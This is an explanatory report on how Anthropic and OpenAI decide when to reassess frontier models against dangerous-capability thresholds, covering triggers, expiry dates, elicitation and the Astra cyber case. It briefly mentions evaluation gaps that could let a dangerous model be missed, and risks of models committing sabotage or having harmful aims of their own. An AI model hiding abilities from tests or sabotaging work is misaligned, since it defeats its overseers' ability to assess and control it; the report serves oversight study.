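When new benchmark results come in, Epoch AI's program recalculates the scores of old models too. A developer's conclusion that its model is not yet dangerous is not updated automatically, so somebody has to decide when to check it again. Some developers have written rules for this that use expiry dates for assessments, triggers (events that require a new assessment), or both. Anthropic used both until February 2026. It now publishes reports on a schedule, but judges for itself whether a model has improved enough to need a new analysis sooner. OpenAI uses triggers but no expiry dates.

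The assessments check whether an AI system has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which its developer promises stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to help someone with a basic scientific education make a biological weapon.

### Anthropic's earlier rule

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2 of its rules on catastrophic risk, the company compared new and existing models with the last one it had assessed comprehensively. It had to carry out another comprehensive assessment in either of two cases:

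- The model had at least four times the effective compute.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and better elicitation had accumulated.

Effective compute expresses a performance gain as the increase in training computation that would have produced it. Anthropic measured the other improvements in calendar time because it had no better way to estimate their effect.

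Which condition came first depended on the speed of progress. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the time until it has grown fourfold is

12 × log 4 / log g months

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, gives an example in which computing and the efficiency of training methods each improve threefold, so effective compute grows ninefold. If that takes a year, a fourfold increase takes 7.6 months, so the six-month limit triggers a new assessment first. If progress is twice as fast, effective compute grows 81-fold in a year and reaches the fourfold trigger after 3.8 months, before the six-month limit.

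The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could also order a comprehensive assessment at any time. The officer and the chief executive decided whether the evidence was good enough. Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold even with elicitation methods available to a moderately well-funded group. Testers had to use versions of the model without any safety training that might hide an ability, and estimate how much the results would improve before the next round of testing. If Anthropic could not show that the model was below the threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it.

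### Room for improvement between tests

An assessment stays valid for longer if the model was well below the threshold when testers examined it. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute. Suppose a model would need exactly six times its effective compute to reach a threshold, and the company tests again after a fourfold increase. The remaining margin is

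6 / 4 = 1.5 times

During a month-long reassessment, effective compute would grow by a factor of 1.2 at the ninefold yearly rate and 1.44 at the 81-fold rate. At the faster rate, the company would finish testing with almost no margin left and no time to add safeguards.

Anthropic dropped the buffer in October 2024. In its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) explains that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish the buffer and that its methods could not predict such a margin with confidence. It thought the risk was small while abilities improved smoothly with scale, but accepted it might need numerical predictions later. The informal forecasts in version 2.2 were easier to make than a sixfold buffer was to establish, but they gave outsiders no figure to check.

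### Anthropic's rule since February 2026

Version 3.0 of the policy replaced the fourfold and six-month triggers. Under version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers every publicly available model. It also covers any internal model that Anthropic has found could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, either from automated AI research or from misalignment (the model having harmful aims of its own).

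Anthropic's policy requires an analysis between reports in two cases. The first is when Anthropic publicly releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. The second is when a model in internal use is found to pose potentially significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, in which case Anthropic has 30 days to publish the analysis. The policy gives no number for "significantly".

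The schedule applies only to Risk Reports. Each report must include test results for every model, but Anthropic doesn't have to rerun every test, and it can analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. The facts in a report can be 30 days old when it is published, and about seven months old just before the next one. If the best model's time horizon doubles every four months, it would grow 3.4-fold in those seven months. Such a large change should set off one of the triggers that apply between reports, but only if Anthropic recognises it.

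The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve a report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. The policy makes no specific allowance for elicitation that improves after a test.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi describes flexibility as the new design's basic principle and accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on. Anthropic had a reason to want flexibility, because it found in 2024 that tests fixed in advance could miss new risks or set off alarms too early. But a company that wants to release a model also has an interest in finding that its latest improvement is not significant. Roughly once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether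 Anthropic followed its procedures, but does not judge the substance of its decisions.

### OpenAI's rule

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks no existing safeguards report addresses. This includes every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, significant new features, and small updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in ability. It also includes internal agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that are substantially more capable than earlier ones. If it is unclear whether a model is covered, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, decides. The group also reviews the test results and recommends what to do, and the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation.

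OpenAI can reuse an earlier assessment of safeguards if it covers the new model's risks. If a model was below "High", the lower of OpenAI's two thresholds, a smaller or fine-tuned version normally needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. This avoids a lot of repeated work, but a wrong assessment of the first model can carry over to every model derived from it.

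OpenAI allows more explicitly for imperfect elicitation than Anthropic now does. Its testers use the strongest settings, the best available harness and a version of the model that rarely refuses. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a "lower bound" on what the model can do, and promises to watch for better methods and reassess its tests "as needed". It doesn't specify when it will do so or how much it allows for capabilities the tests miss.

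Both policies are voluntary, and they do not include all of the companies' legal obligations. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices align with a California law and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It covers model reporting, among other duties, but the Preparedness Framework remains the basis for how OpenAI manages the most serious risks. Anthropic also handles legal requirements in separate documents, so readers can't determine from its policy alone when a new report on a model is legally due.

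### When no test can rule a capability out

As models improve, a developer may be unable to show whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's 2025 rule treated this as a crossing, but the outcome depended heavily on who judged the evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would have liked. It also published a report on the risk that the model might commit sabotage, as it had promised to do for models clearly stronger than Claude Opus 4.5. The report was a sensible precaution, but the rule would have required stronger measures only if Anthropic had decided that its own evidence was inadequate.

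Version 3.4 has no general rule that an unresolved case counts as a crossing. Anthropic must instead describe the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. But it promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, so it doesn't have to prove again for each new model that they are necessary.

The threshold for automated AI research is especially hard to test because it can depend on the speed of progress. One way to cross it is for progress to reach twice both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Automation must also plausibly have caused much of the speedup, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further. METR's later estimate of the speedup at Anthropic was too uncertain to show whether the pace had doubled.

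OpenAI's policy doesn't require it to treat an uncertain result as crossing a threshold either. The Safety Advisory Group can ask for more thorough tests, and OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold. In August 2026 it had to apply this policy to the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out abilities at "Critical", its highest level. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

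Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, after a preliminary finding that Astra might have such capabilities, OpenAI paused work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements and continued testing. On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level. The early precautions were therefore justified, and waiting for a firm result would have delayed them by more than three weeks.

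The thresholds and safeguards also needed revision. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was still rewriting the framework eleven days after the warning about Astra. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* notes that much of the framework dated from 2023.

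### A better version without a new release

A model can improve while its name stays the same, as AISI found with the newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview. The table applies the three policies to such a version, and to an unchanged model that does better because someone has built a better harness:

| What changed | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
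| The public gets a better version under the old name | New assessment if effective compute has grown fourfold or six months of improvements have accumulated | New analysis if Anthropic considers it significantly more capable | New tests if the gain is unexpectedly large and existing safeguards may not cover the risk |
| The better version stays inside the company | Same as above | New analysis if Anthropic finds significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research | New tests if it is an agent in internal use with substantially greater ability, or if OpenAI selects that version for testing |
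| The model is unchanged but has a better harness | New assessment after six months of accumulated improvements | Coverage in the next Risk Report | Reassessment "as needed" |

Only version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has numerical triggers, and even those could miss a sudden improvement. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during a model's initial training, so gains from later training might not have counted. If a better version appeared two months after the last assessment, the Responsible Scaling Officer would have had to decide whether to assess it before the six-month limit.

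Version 3.4 could also fail to trigger a new assessment of an internal model that had improved only at hacking, because the trigger for internal models covers only misalignment and automated research. Anthropic could still assess the model if it decided that hacking skill made sabotage more dangerous. OpenAI's framework covers this case better because cybersecurity is one of the three areas it tracks. But if OpenAI already has safeguards in place for the High level, an improved model needs a new assessment only if it could plausibly reach Critical.

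Rules that require tests after a significant improvement are also partly circular, because somebody usually has to test a model to find out that it has improved. A developer can avoid this by running a few automated tests on every new version, whether or not anyone expects a gain. Version 2.2 came close to this with its routine preliminary assessments, although it required them only "as needed".

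### Dates, triggers and the cost of testing

A fixed date for reassessment works even if nobody has noticed an improvement. It also catches gradual gains from better prompts and tools, and outsiders can easily check whether a company has met it. But capabilities can change by very different amounts in the same interval. In six months, a time horizon grows 2.8-fold if it doubles every four months and eightfold if it doubles every two months.

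A capability trigger requires tests sooner when progress is fast and avoids unnecessary ones when little has changed. But it can miss an improvement if the benchmark is saturated. Using a date and a capability trigger together, as Anthropic once did, protects against both late tests and missed improvements better than using either alone.

Testing more often is not always safer. Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months, which the company found led teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones and better methods. It said one round finished three days late because staff were improving their elicitation. Some of its tests still lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step. Anthropic extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The problem is plausible, but this is one company's account of itself, and the longer interval was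 also convenient for it.

Testing less often can be better when more frequent tests would be rushed and miss much of what a model can do. Suppose the best model's time horizon doubles every four months. A careful test every six months gives a result that is accurate on the first day and too low by a factor of 2.8 just before the next test. A rushed test every three months that measures only half of the horizon gives a result that is too low by a factor of 2 on the first day and 3.4 just before the next test, so the six-month schedule is better. If rushing misses only a tenth of the horizon, the error grows from a factor of 1.1 to 1.9, and testing every three months is better.

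Anthropic did not publish a measurement of how much its rushed tests missed. Elicitation can matter more than three months of progress, as AISI found when it raised the token limit on its cyber tasks.

OpenAI tries to limit the effort by running automated tests on every model its policy covers and adding slower work, such as attacks by experts and laboratory studies, when the Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence. It decides in advance which test scores suggest that a model has crossed a capability threshold. If a model scores lower, the group may conclude without further study that it has not reached the threshold, so a weak harness in the automated tests could cause the group to miss a dangerous model.
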